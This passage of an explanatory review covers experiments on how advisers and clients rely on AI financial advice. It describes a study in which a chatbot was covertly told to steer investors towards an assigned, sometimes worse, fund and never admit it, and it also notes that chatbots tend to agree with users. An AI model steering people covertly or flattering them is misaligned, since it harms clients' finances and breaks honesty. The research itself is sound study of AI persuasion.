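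Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the effect of discretion in a randomised trial with 428 businesses that let customers pay later. These lenders used a model's recommendations to decide how much credit to allow, and half of them received a slider for adjusting the recommended amount. The slider reduced credit risk overall, but the improvement came only from lending to private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. When more information about a firm was available to the model, the lenders' judgement made no detectable difference.

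Where lenders were competing for a customer, their slider adjustments increased both credit risk and later sales. The lenders may have accepted the risk to win business, which the model wasn't trained to do, so late payments alone don't show whether the adjustments were mistakes. A financial adviser might overrule a model for a similar reason, and whether this serves the client depends on whose goal the adviser is pursuing.

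Seeing a model's reasons can help professionals choose when to overrule it. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, varied whether loan evaluators saw the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators who saw them chose their disagreements better, though they didn't disagree much more often, as Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The useful disagreements came mostly when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Working with the algorithm, evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones, but decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed too often. It is unclear whether seeing reasons would also help with a chatbot, which can write a fluent justification for a bad recommendation.

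Professionals can also check AI advice too little. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés with help from AI. He argues that people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI gets better, so they can make worse decisions with a very good model than with a mediocre one. An adviser who approves AI-drafted plans without checking them closely may be no more useful as a safeguard than one who rejects them all.

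### Pride, income and good reasons for caution

An adviser who rejects AI advice may be protecting her status or fees, or she may be doing her job properly. Advisers in Advisor360's survey said they wanted the final say, which fits either explanation.

An adviser's duty to her client can require her to reject advice that is probably right. Suppose an AI recommends transferring a client's pension, and such recommendations are right 80% of the time. A bad transfer costs the client $50,000, while missing a good one costs $10,000. Following the AI then costs the client $10,000 on average (20% of $50,000), while ignoring it costs $8,000 (80% of $10,000). The adviser should therefore ignore the recommendation, unless she can find out which recommendations are wrong.

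Legal liability is a separate concern that often leads to the same decision. Suppose the AI improves until it is right 95% of the time. Following its advice now costs the client $2,500 on average, and ignoring it costs $9,500, so the adviser should follow it. But a client is more likely to sue over a transfer that went wrong than over one that never happened. An adviser who worries about being sued may still ignore the advice, protecting herself at the client's expense.

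The law can also give professionals a reason to examine AI advice critically. Yang and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, and the EU's data-protection law, which promotes human intervention in automated decisions. Neither rule is a reason to reject a particular recommendation.

Knowledge of the client is the strongest reason for overruling a model. A client may tell her adviser that she is planning a divorce long before any form or bank account shows it. Without this information, a model could recommend tying up money she will need within a year. The Chinese officers and the lenders with the slider both did best where they were likely to have information the model lacked.

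Advisers may also be overconfident. When Logg and colleagues let lay people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% preferred an algorithm's to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own, even though they had no fees to protect or clients to worry about. Overconfidence would also explain why the security professionals ignored human advice as well as algorithmic advice, while dislike of AI alone would not.

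### How to tell the motives apart

Asking advisers about their motives won't settle the matter, because an adviser who is protecting her fees can sincerely believe that she is protecting her client. Experiments could do better by changing one condition at a time:

| What to change | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Attribute the same advice to an AI or to a colleague | If advisers discount only the AI's, they distrust AI or feel threatened by it; if they discount both equally, overconfidence is more likely |
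| Have the firm accept legal responsibility when an adviser follows the AI | If advisers then follow it more, liability was holding them back |
| Pay advisers a fixed salary instead of a share of client assets | If they then follow the AI more, income was a motive |
| Give advisers facts about the client that the model lacks | If they overrule the AI more often and their decisions improve, their knowledge of the client is valuable |

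Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) did something like the last of these in medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, they gave radiologists AI predictions and contextual information that the AI lacked, and varied the two separately. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. None of the finance experiments described here varied legal liability, so we don't know how much of advisers' caution it explains.

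A trial now under way should at least show how planners use a generative AI tool. In *Leveraging Technology to Enhance Access to Financial Advice*, d'Astous and Voigt (2026) registered a plan to have Canadian certified planners recommend portfolios for hypothetical clients. Some of the planners will have access to the tool. About 2,000 consumers will then make their own investment choices with no advice or with advice from a planner, a planner with access to AI, or ChatGPT directly. Unlike the German experiment, the trial includes advice that actually comes from human planners. The researchers had posted no results when they updated the registration on 3 November 2026.

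According to the same update, the researchers wanted 1,000 planners but couldn't recruit enough, so they are adding at least 150 self-described financial advisers from an online panel. They now expect about 100 advisers with AI and 100 without. With groups of that size, the trial can reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, compared with about 0.18 under the original plan, so it could miss a small effect of AI on the advisers' recommendations.

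## Do clients follow AI advice too little or too much?

Clients do both. In some experiments, people refused help from an algorithm that they knew made the best possible choices. In others, they took a chatbot's advice to invest in a fund that was certain to leave them worse off. Their reactions seem to depend less on a settled opinion of AI than on whether they are choosing an adviser or have already heard the advice, and on whether they can see the AI's mistakes.

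### Students who turned down the best available help

In *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2022) gave 160 German students four small investment problems. In each one, a student could build a portfolio from two shares or let a robo-adviser do it. The robo-adviser followed a fixed rule of choosing the portfolio with the highest expected payment. The students knew this rule and knew that the robo-adviser could not predict the next dividend.

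Each student earned the portfolio's dividend divided by its variance, a measure of how widely the dividend could swing. In the first problem, each company's shares had an equal chance of paying 8 each or nothing, independently of the other company's. Any two shares had an expected total dividend of 8, but one share of each company had half the variance of two shares of the same company. The mixed pair therefore earned a student €1.25 on average, and the matching pair about €0.63. In the last two problems, the shares rose and fell together, so mixing them gave no protection.

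The students handed only 258 of their 640 decisions, or 40%, to the robo-adviser. Fifty-three students never used it, and 34 used it every time. Those who always used it could expect to earn €8.13, while those who never did chose portfolios worth €6.36 on average.

Half the students decided for another participant, who would learn who had chosen for them and might ask why. These students handed over 39.7% of their decisions, compared with 40.9% among students deciding for themselves. The researchers had expected them to hand over more, since nobody could blame them for using a method known to be the best. Students deciding for others took more care over the decisions they kept, choosing the best portfolio in 41% of them, compared with 30% among the other students.

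Students refused the robo-adviser in 382 decisions, and in 137 of those they found the best portfolio on their own. The other 245, or 38% of all decisions, are the clear cases of under-reliance. They don't prove that the students disliked algorithms, because the experiment offered no human adviser for comparison, and the students might have refused one too. Some may have thought they saw a pattern in the past dividends, which were random. Others may have preferred to solve the puzzle themselves when only a euro or two was at stake.

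### Choosing by returns

In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023), young adults acting as investors could tie their pay to the results of either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns and had no strong preference between the two. After seeing a mistake, they didn't lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in the manager, contrary to what earlier research on algorithm aversion had suggested.

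They were still slow to move to the algorithm because they had trouble telling skill from luck. Suppose an algorithm beats a manager in two years out of three. An investor who always follows last year's winner will choose the manager a third of the time, even with no dislike of algorithms. Clients can therefore rely too little on a good algorithm for the same reason they stay with a lucky fund manager.

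### Relying on a poor stock forecaster

Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, found that people made the opposite mistake. In their study, 288 students at Osaka University looked at a year of prices for an unnamed American share and forecast what its price would be 30 days later. They then saw an algorithm's forecast and made a final forecast of their own. A perfect forecast earned 1,200 yen, and each percentage point of error cost 60 yen, so a forecast that was 8% off earned 720 yen and one that was 18.4% off earned 96.

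Some students learned that their algorithm's forecasts were off by 4.9% on average, and others learned that their algorithm's were off by 18.4%. When students could revise their own forecasts freely, they gave the more accurate algorithm a weight of 0.52 and the less accurate one 0.47, a difference that could easily be chance. They had no experience of the task, so they couldn't know whether an average error of 18.4% was worse than their own.

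Other students first made ten practice forecasts and saw that their own average error was about 8%. They gave the bad algorithm a weight of only 0.17, but even that made their final forecasts less accurate than their first ones. A poor forecaster's advice can still help if its errors tend to offset the client's own, but here they didn't. When students had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's instead of blending them, those who had practised still chose the bad algorithm's 20% of the time, which raised their average error from 6.6% to 7.8%.

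Practice also made students less willing to use the good algorithm, even though it showed them that the algorithm forecast better than they did. They chose its forecast over their own 62% of the time without practice and 48% with it. This did not make their final forecasts significantly worse. In the same experiment, people used a bad algorithm too much.

The researchers thought that people who had to pay for forecasts might refuse to buy bad ones. The later bidding experiment by Hanaki and colleagues gives little support for this, since participants overpaid most for the least accurate forecasts.

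### How far a chatbot moves a pension

Clients usually ask a chatbot for something more complicated than the single number a forecasting algorithm supplies, such as a way to divide up a pension. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. The employees all bore the investment risk in their own workplace pensions. After choosing, each employee saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise the portfolio. Each received a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won, depending on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation.

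Both recommendations came from OpenAI models that had received the same information. GPT-4 Turbo's aggressive portfolio put 30% in one of the riskiest products, while GPT-4o's cautious one put only 5% there. The researchers placed each employee's final choice on a scale from 0 (the cautious portfolio) to 1 (the aggressive one). The two groups' average positions differed by 0.37, which means that 37% of the difference between the two models' advice ended up in people's portfolios. About four in five employees changed something, and nearly all of these moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance.

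That is neither clearly too much nor too little, because neither portfolio was the right answer. The aggressive advice led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, but didn't detectably improve their expected return per unit of risk. Some answers did suggest overconfidence. When asked to compare their first portfolio with the recommendation, 27% of employees believed their own offered both a higher return and a lower risk, but the researchers calculated that this was true of about 3%. Employees who believed this changed their portfolios as much as others did, but moved less towards the AI's advice.

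### Can users tell good chatbot advice from bad?

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), compared people's opinions of chatbots with how well the chatbots helped them. Each of the 64 participants played an invented investor, such as a cautious 30-year-old who wanted steady dividends. They described the investor's preferences to a chatbot, discussed four shares with it, and ranked the shares by how likely they were to buy them. Financial experts had prepared a correct ranking for each investor.

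The score was a correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 is the average for random guessing and −1 means the reverse order. With four shares, swapping two neighbours lowers the score from 1 to 0.8. Participants scored 0.11 on average with a chatbot that ignored the investor's preferences and 0.31 with one that used them. The benefit depended on the chatbot getting those preferences right. The score was 0.48 when it did and −0.23, worse than guessing, when it did not.

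Participants rated the personalised chatbot about the same as the other one for trust, usefulness and overall satisfaction, and clearly higher only for the information it provided. In another comparison, they preferred a chatbot with an extroverted manner to a conscientious one, even though the conscientious one helped them choose better.

The study had few participants, split between two comparisons, so it could have missed modest differences in the ratings. Role-play also makes bad advice harder to recognise, because participants have no real savings or worries to check it against. The chatbots ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, so their misunderstandings are weak evidence of how the best models would perform, even those of 2025. A stronger model would probably misunderstand fewer clients, but nothing in these results suggests that clients would notice when they were misunderstood.

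### A fund that is always worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered clients two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Once a client had decided how much to invest, the fund with the lower fee was better whatever the market did, so the researchers did not need experts to rank the options.

To see why, suppose provider A charges $1 for each purchase and 2% of the final value, while provider B charges $3 for each purchase and 1% of the final value. A client invests x dollars each time. After the purchase fee, x − 1 goes into A's fund or x − 3 into B's. The market then multiplies either amount by the same growth factor, G, and the provider takes its percentage:

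A pays (x − 1) × 0.98 × G

B pays (x − 3) × 0.99 × G

G is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. A pays more if 0.98x − 0.98 is greater than 0.99x − 2.97, that is, if x is below 199. If a client invests $100 at a time, A pays 97.02 × G and B pays 96.03 × G. If she invests $300, A pays 293.02 × G and B pays 294.03 × G. Economists say that A dominates B for the client with $100, because she should choose A whether she expects a boom or a crash and whether she enjoys risk or hates it.

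The general rule has the same form. If A has the lower purchase fee and the higher final fee, A is better whenever x is below

[B's purchase fee × (1 − B's final fee) − A's purchase fee × (1 − A's final fee)] / (A's final fee − B's final fee)

In the experiment, A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and B charged 6 units and 3%. The cut-off was therefore (6 × 0.97 − 2 × 0.91) / (0.09 − 0.03), or about 66.7 units.

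The researchers ran the experiment online in April and May 2026. Each investor received 100 units in each of six periods and chose a fixed amount, from 15 to 100, to put into the index each period. The rest went into an account that paid no interest. Investors saw the exact fees only after setting this amount, and then chose a provider. Some chose without advice, and others first exchanged messages with an adviser.

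The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. When the researchers gave it a neutral request, it identified the better fund 99% of the time. For the experiment, however, they told it to promote a randomly chosen fund, steer investors subtly and never admit doing so. The quality of its advice therefore depended on an instruction that the client couldn't see.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how that percentage changed with each kind of adviser.

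| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no sponsor mentioned | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot provided by the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, earning a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Working financial adviser, earning a commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot with no sponsor raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Assuming its advice never pushed anyone away from the fund it promoted, it corrected about two-thirds of the investors who would otherwise have chosen badly and misled almost half of those who would have chosen well.

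Investors resisted bad advice a little more than good advice. About 87% followed the chatbot when it was right, and about 66% when it was wrong. They were also slightly less satisfied with the bad advice, rating it 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for the good advice. Their resistance was too weak to protect most of them. But with effects of this size, the chatbot would still improve investors' choices overall if it promoted the better fund more than about 55% of the time, which an honest version would easily do.

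### Who could resist?

Investors who chose well without advice were still easy to mislead. For those who put at least 67 units into the index each time, B was the better fund, and 87.7% chose it without advice. Only about 48% did when either chatbot promoted the worse fund. Among those who invested less, 28.1% chose correctly without advice, but at least 74% did when a chatbot promoted the better fund.

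The first group may have known less than their score suggests. Without advice, most people in both groups chose B, which had the lower percentage fee. Choosing the lower percentage is a familiar rule of thumb, but here it was right only for large investments. The chatbot may therefore have talked many people out of a habit, which is probably easier than talking them out of a conclusion they had worked out.

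Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. In that version, another participant played the bank and could earn £2.50, depending on which fund the investor chose. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund would trigger it. A clearer warning might work better. The estimate is also imprecise enough that even this vague warning could have kept up to about 9 investors in 100 out of the worse fund.

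Human advisers were less persuasive than the chatbot. The two columns in the table differ by about 31 points for lay advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting, and by about 53 points for the chatbot with no sponsor. Some advisers may have been too honest to recommend the worse fund, whereas the chatbot had instructions never to recommend the fund it wasn't promoting. But honesty can't be the whole explanation, because lay advisers also persuaded fewer people than the bank's chatbot when promoting the better fund. The researchers' analysis of the conversations tentatively suggests that the chatbot argued more persuasively.

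Working financial advisers came closer to matching the chatbots at persuading investors. The researchers recruited 200 people who said this was their job and paired each with an investor. When promoting the better fund, these advisers persuaded about 6 fewer investors in 100 than the two chatbots did, taken together, a difference that was only weakly significant. When promoting the worse fund, they did almost as well as the chatbots, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers planned this part of the study as exploratory, and it is too small to show that chatbots persuade better than professionals.

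Investors also had little reason to check what they heard. At the index's average growth, choosing the worse fund would have cost someone who invested all 100 units less than 6 pence, and no investor stood to lose more than about 9 pence on average. Investors may not have realised how little was at stake. Still, people choosing a fund for 30 years of savings would have far more reason to use a calculator or ask somebody else. The researchers also ran the versions of the experiment one after another, so the groups were not perfectly matched, though adjusting for investors' backgrounds changed the results very little.

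### Why people refuse one algorithm and follow another

The experiments differ in more than their results. The table sets them side by side, together with a study by Merkle.

| Study | Decision | What participants earned | Kind of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filiz and colleagues | Build a portfolio or hand the task over | A few euros, based on dividends and risk | Robo-adviser with a fixed rule, known to be optimal | Used for 40% of decisions |
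| Germann and Merkle | Choose a fund manager or an algorithm | Pay tied to the chosen one's results | Investment algorithm | No strong preference for either |
| Tse and colleagues | Revise a share-price forecast | Up to 1,200 yen for accuracy | Forecasting algorithm with a known average error | Weight of 0.17 for an algorithm worse than the participants |
| Choi and colleagues | Revise a pension portfolio | 500 to 30,000 won, based on simulated returns | Fixed recommendations from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 37% of the difference in advice passed into portfolios |
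| Takayanagi and colleagues | Rank four shares for an invented investor | £10 an hour | Chatbots running on Llama 3.1 8B | Similar ratings for better and worse chatbots |
| Greubel and colleagues | Choose between two funds | The value of the investment, usually a pound or two | Chatbot running on GPT-5 mini | About two-thirds followed it to the worse fund |
| Merkle | Follow a recommendation, or choose an adviser | Pay linked to decisions | ChatGPT | Followed more than a professional, but chosen less often |

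*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) offers the best clue to reconciling these findings. In three experiments with 1,176 people, participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. So people who would not have picked ChatGPT as an adviser were more likely to follow its advice than a professional's once they saw it.

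This makes sense if people choose an adviser by reputation but judge advice by its content. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research in which participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI when asked who could best solve their problem. Pollsters ask much the same question, so people who say they trust human advisers more may still follow a chatbot's plan after reading it. The students in the German experiment were also choosing an adviser, and they had to hand over the whole decision before seeing what the robo-adviser would do. The Osaka students and the Korean employees saw the advice first and could follow as much of it as they liked. Tse and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its answer.

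Merkle's result doesn't necessarily mean that people favour AI as a source. If ChatGPT and the professional recommended different things, participants may have followed ChatGPT more because its recommendations were more appealing. By contrast, the savings-bank customers described earlier followed advice more when a banker was involved.

Seeing an adviser's mistakes also affects whether people follow its advice, but it doesn't always improve their judgement. The Osaka students cut the bad algorithm's weight from 0.47 to 0.17 once they had seen their own results, because they could then compare its error rate with theirs. In Merkle's experiments, seeing interim investment results weakened people's preference for ChatGPT's advice by distracting them from its quality. A client who watches every result may therefore abandon good advice too soon. Investors choosing between the two funds, by contrast,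 saw no results before deciding, so nothing exposed the bad advice. The German students also saw no results until they had finished all four problems, so visible mistakes can't explain why they avoided the robo-adviser.

These experiments don't show how much talking to a chatbot adds to the effect of simply seeing its answer, because none of them gave people identical advice both as a number and through a conversation. A chatbot can answer objections and explain why a fee is worth paying, which a robo-adviser's questionnaire cannot do. This probably helped the chatbot that promoted the worse fund. But people can rely too much on advice without a conversation, as the Osaka students did when they gave too much weight to a bare number. Choi and colleagues also detected no extra effect when they added a short written explanation to the recommended portfolio.

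## Does the source or the wording of advice decide whether it is trusted?

A client may prefer an adviser's answer to a chatbot's because the recommendation is better, the explanation is plainer or the adviser is qualified. Suppose a planner tells a man to pay off his credit card before buying a laptop, explains why in two plain sentences and signs as a certified planner. A chatbot gives him six bullet points and suggests splitting the money between the two. If he prefers the planner's answer, any of these differences could be the reason.

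Showing everyone the same text under different labels can measure the effect of the label, but it leaves out the differences in wording that people meet in practice. Comparing real answers from advisers and chatbots keeps the wording realistic, but the recommendations differ too. Kapadia and colleagues avoided both problems with the design mentioned earlier, which varies the wording and the label but not the recommendation.

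### One recommendation in three styles

The researchers wrote eight cases of 100 to 150 words, each about a person facing a financial decision. The decisions ranged from small ones, such as whether to buy travel insurance, to large ones, such as whether to go to graduate school. For each case, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant wrote advice as a "neutral AI financial assistant", and the researchers checked it. They then wrote two more versions of each piece of advice by hand, keeping the same facts, numbers, main reasoning and recommendation.

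| Style | Voice and reasoning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Impersonal and analytical, with conditions | "If the card charges more interest than savings earn, repaying it first lowers the total cost." |
| Expert | Professional and measured, based on principles and long-term goals | "I'd clear the card first. Expensive debt makes every later goal harder to reach." |
| Online community | Informal, based on personal experience | "I bought the laptop and was still paying for it two years later. Kill the card first." |

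Three people who didn't know the intended styles identified them correctly 92% of the time. In five of the eight sets, they also noticed extra information that might matter, mostly in the online-community versions, so the versions did not have exactly the same content.

Of the 285 participants, 100 saw a correct source label ("AI Financial Assistant", "Certified Financial Planner" or "Online Community Forum"), 92 saw no label and 93 saw a false one. Each person rated one piece of advice for each of four cases on ten seven-point scales, then ranked all three versions of the advice for a fifth case.

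### The planner's voice without the planner's name

Among people who saw no labels, 47.8% ranked the expert style first, 31.5% the online-community style and 20.7% the AI style. The figures for all 285 people were similar, at 47.4%, 29.1% and 23.5%. Wording alone can therefore make people prefer one version of the same recommendation. But preferences varied a lot. More than half of participants ranked a style other than the expert one first, and agreement between participants' rankings was only 0.065 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

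The ratings also favoured the expert style, which scored higher than the AI style on nine of the ten scales, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*). The two styles scored about the same on the tenth, acknowledging risks. For trust, the difference was about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. Without labels, the expert style still scored higher on eight scales, with the largest difference (0.60) in how well the advice fitted the person's situation.

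That paper came out in August 2026, a month before the one with the rankings. Both describe the same 285 people, so the August paper, which analyses only their ratings, doesn't provide independent confirmation.

The AI style may have done badly partly because it was unusually stiff. The researchers compared their texts with 72 real ones on similar topics. Their AI versions had no contractions, while real AI texts had about one per 100 words. On a formality scale, their AI versions scored 0.82 and the real AI texts 0.53. The expert versions were closer to real professional writing, scoring 0.80 against 0.73. A chatbot writing in its usual way might have narrowed the gap with the expert style, or even done better.

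Labels had a narrower effect. Compared with no label, the expert label raised ratings of the source's knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations and ratings of the message itself by 0.19. The AI label made no clear difference to either rating or to how risky the advice seemed.

The expert label also raised people's stated willingness to follow the advice by 0.21 standard deviations, about as much as expert wording did. But the online-community label raised it by 0.19, and few people would follow advice more readily because it came from strangers on a forum. More likely, the group without labels gave slightly lower ratings overall, either by chance or because anonymous advice seemed suspect.

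The same explanation may apply to the August paper's finding on false labels. The AI-style text scored 0.42 standard deviations higher for fit and for overall quality with a false label than with no label. But a correct AI label raised the score for fit by 0.40, so the improvement on that scale probably had little to do with deception. The paper also reports that false labels changed some of the differences between styles, but only two of its 40 tests for such combined effects were significant, the number expected from chance alone. The September analysis found no sign that a label's effect depended on the wording.

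Few participants thought the label had influenced them. When asked what mattered in their rankings, 66% chose clear reasoning and 7% chose the displayed source. Some participants saw no label, but even if everyone in that 7% had seen one, they would be only about a tenth of those who did. However, people don't always know what influences them, and the expert label did change participants' ratings.

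### Predicting one opinion from another

The September paper's fullest statistical model explains 82.9% of the variation in intended reliance, but it predicts each person's answer mainly from their other ratings on the same form, including trust. People who would trust the advice will usually feel comfortable following it, so the high percentage doesn't mean the researchers found nearly everything that makes people follow financial advice.

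The 82.9% figure shows that people's opinions of a piece of advice are correlated. It doesn't show that raising trust would cause more people to follow advice, or how many would follow it with their own money.

Without those ratings, the model explained 14.8% of the variation. By a rough calculation, about 10 of those percentage points still came from a self-report of how familiar each person found the situation.

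The effect of wording can be estimated in a similar way. On intended reliance, the online-community style scored an average of 0.07 standard deviations higher than the AI style, and the expert style 0.23 higher. The variance of the three styles' averages is about 0.009, so wording explains roughly 1% of the variation. Stable differences between people explain about 21%, since some are more willing than others to follow any advice. Wording affected people's opinions more consistently than the label did, but neither came close to determining whether a particular person would trust the advice.

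The experiment also can't show how much the recommendation itself matters, because the recommendation never varied. People might prefer good advice in a dull style to bad advice in an expert one, but they would first have to tell the good advice from the bad. In the share-ranking study described earlier, participants gave similar ratings to chatbots that helped them more and those that helped them less.

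### When any answer can sound expert

A chatbot can write in an expert style on request, so the style is a poor guide to quality. Suppose 80 of every 100 answers to a pension question are right, and 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones are written in an expert style. Then 72 of the 78 answers in that style are right, so a client who sees it can raise their confidence from 80% to 92%. If a chatbot writes all 100 answers in that style, the style doesn't help the client tell right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence should stay at 80%.

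Telling a model to be an expert doesn't reliably make it more accurate either. In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested instructions such as "You are a world-class physics expert" on difficult academic questions and found no dependable improvement. Telling a model to be a layperson or a child often made it less accurate. The tests did not cover financial advice, but the results are consistent with the small drop in financial-literacy scores that Niszczota and Abbas found when they told models to act as advisers.

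Polished advice is most dangerous where errors are hard to spot. A finance professor argues in Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* that AI is reliable in common cases but unreliable in unusual ones, such as exercising stock options or drawing up a divorce settlement. It may sound most confident in the cases where it is least reliable, and mistakes there tend to be expensive. A client facing one of these decisions for the first time has little to judge the answer by except how it sounds.

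Kapadia and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between sounding qualified ("presentational authority") and having the knowledge, review and responsibility that a qualification implies ("epistemic authority"). A human planner can also sound more qualified than she is, but she has usually had to pass exams and can lose her licence.

Judging by style can also lead people to reject good advice. Participants thought the AI-style advice was more likely to cause financial harm than the expert version, although both recommended the same thing. Their preference was partly reasonable, though, because they found the expert version easier to read and less likely to mislead a beginner, and a client is more likely to carry out a plan she understands.

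### What people would rather tell an AI

The adviser's identity can matter before there is any advice to judge, because clients first have to decide whom to tell about their problem. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments on this choice by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. As mentioned earlier, participants in this research rated human advisers as more competent than AI. When the two were described as similarly competent, most people preferred the human and would pay more for one, but that preference reversed when the problem was embarrassing.

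In the first experiment, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit-card debt. For some, the cause was unavoidable medical bills, and for others it was frivolous spending. Everyone chose whether to explain the problem to a human or an AI and rated how embarrassed they would be. Most chose the human unless the cause was embarrassing.

The second experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the two advisers were, using descriptions and ratings from independent experts. People favoured the AI more when it was more skilled and when the problem was more embarrassing. Either factor could be enough to make them choose it, for instance when the problem was being caught exaggerating their professional qualifications.

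The researchers conclude that people weigh competence against the fear of being judged. Suppose a woman rates a planner's competence at 8 out of 10 and a chatbot's at 6, a 2-point lead for the planner. If her debts came from medical bills, she may fear the planner's judgement by only 1 point more than the chatbot's, so she chooses the planner. If they came from online shopping, she may fear it by 5 points more, so she chooses the chatbot. This assumes she gives competence and fear equal weight, which a real client might not. According to the study, the two factors together predicted better than either alone whether people would disclose a problem.

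In the third experiment, people described a real, embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own to a human or an AI adviser, and earned more for disclosing more. Two reviewers scored how directly people admitted the cause, how much detail they gave and whether they justified themselves. People offered justifications to humans 33% of the time and to AI 15% of the time. Vereckey gives no figures for directness or detail, so this result alone doesn't establish that people disclosed more to the AI. A justification can also contain information an adviser needs. For example, an adviser should change the plan for a client who says, "I overspent because I was off work with depression."

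If people do tell an AI more than they tell a human adviser, the AI could sometimes give better advice even if it is less competent. If a client tells her planner that a $12,000 debt from shopping came from home repairs, the repayment plan will ignore the shopping, and the debt may return. So, who makes a similar point about finding a problem's root cause, also warns that the AI's advantage disappears if people think a human will eventually read what they typed.

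*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) examined people's choice between a human and an AI for sharing an emotional experience. Those who chose the AI thought it much less judgemental than a human, by 1.17 standard deviations, while those who chose a human saw no such difference. If clients are similar, an adviser's reputation for tact could matter as much as the technology.

A chatbot that doesn't judge its users may also fail to challenge them. In other work by So with Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross, an ordinary chatbot did about as little to correct people's financial misconceptions as asking them to pause and think again, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. One reason, So says, is that chatbots tend to agree with their users. Someone whose debts come from shopping may find it easier to admit this to such a chatbot, but may be less likely to be told to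 stop.

### Judging advice for somebody else

Participants in the style experiment judged advice to invented people, which may have made the source seem less important than it is. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarises research in which people preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but rated AI advice just as highly when they were bystanders. This could help explain why the savings-bank customers in Yang and colleagues' study, who were deciding about real investments, were clearly affected by knowing that a banker was involved.

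People's opinions of an adviser can also be a poor guide to what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a real donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human, yet all three groups donated similar amounts, so neither kind of adviser seems to have had much influence. Chatbots can change decisions in other settings, as the one promoting the worse fund did.

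The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes two studies in which people said they preferred human experts to AI, more strongly in health care than in finance. But they revised their judgements by similar amounts in response to AI in both fields.

Participants in the style experiment were also unusually familiar with AI. Three-quarters used it regularly or frequently, and 66% had used it for personal finance at least once. They came from an online panel and averaged 2.66 out of 3 on a short test of financial knowledge. People with less experience might rely more on a label because they would have more trouble judging the reasoning.

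Kapadia and colleagues recruited ordinary adults, not financial advisers, as judges. Advisers might judge the recommendation regardless of its wording, or they might prefer the expert style even more strongly because it resembles their own. If advisers ranked the same texts without labels, with some of the recommendations made deliberately wrong, the results would show whether professional training helps people tell good advice from bad advice that sounds professional.

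## Why does one product's failure become a verdict on AI?

An adviser who catches a chatbot in a mistake may stop using it. She may also go further and decide that other companies' chatbots would do no better. Experiments have found both reactions, often more strongly towards algorithms than towards people. The second reaction can be reasonable if the products have enough in common.

### Giving up on the algorithm that made the mistake

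Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied the first reaction. In five studies, participants made forecasts from real data, such as how well MBA students would do or how many airline passengers would leave each US state. Some first watched an algorithm make forecasts, while others watched a human, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's.

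People who had watched the algorithm were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even though the human forecast less accurately. This was true even of those who had seen the algorithm beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. If an algorithm is wrong 30% of the time and a human 40%, anyone who watches the algorithm long enough will see it fail, but switching to the human will add ten errors per hundred forecasts.

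The effect may not always occur in investing. In Germann and Merkle's study, young investors lost confidence no faster in an algorithm that made mistakes than in a fund manager who did. These experiments also look only at how people treat a single algorithm before and after it makes a mistake, and someone who stops using it may have no opinion about other algorithms.

### From one algorithm to another

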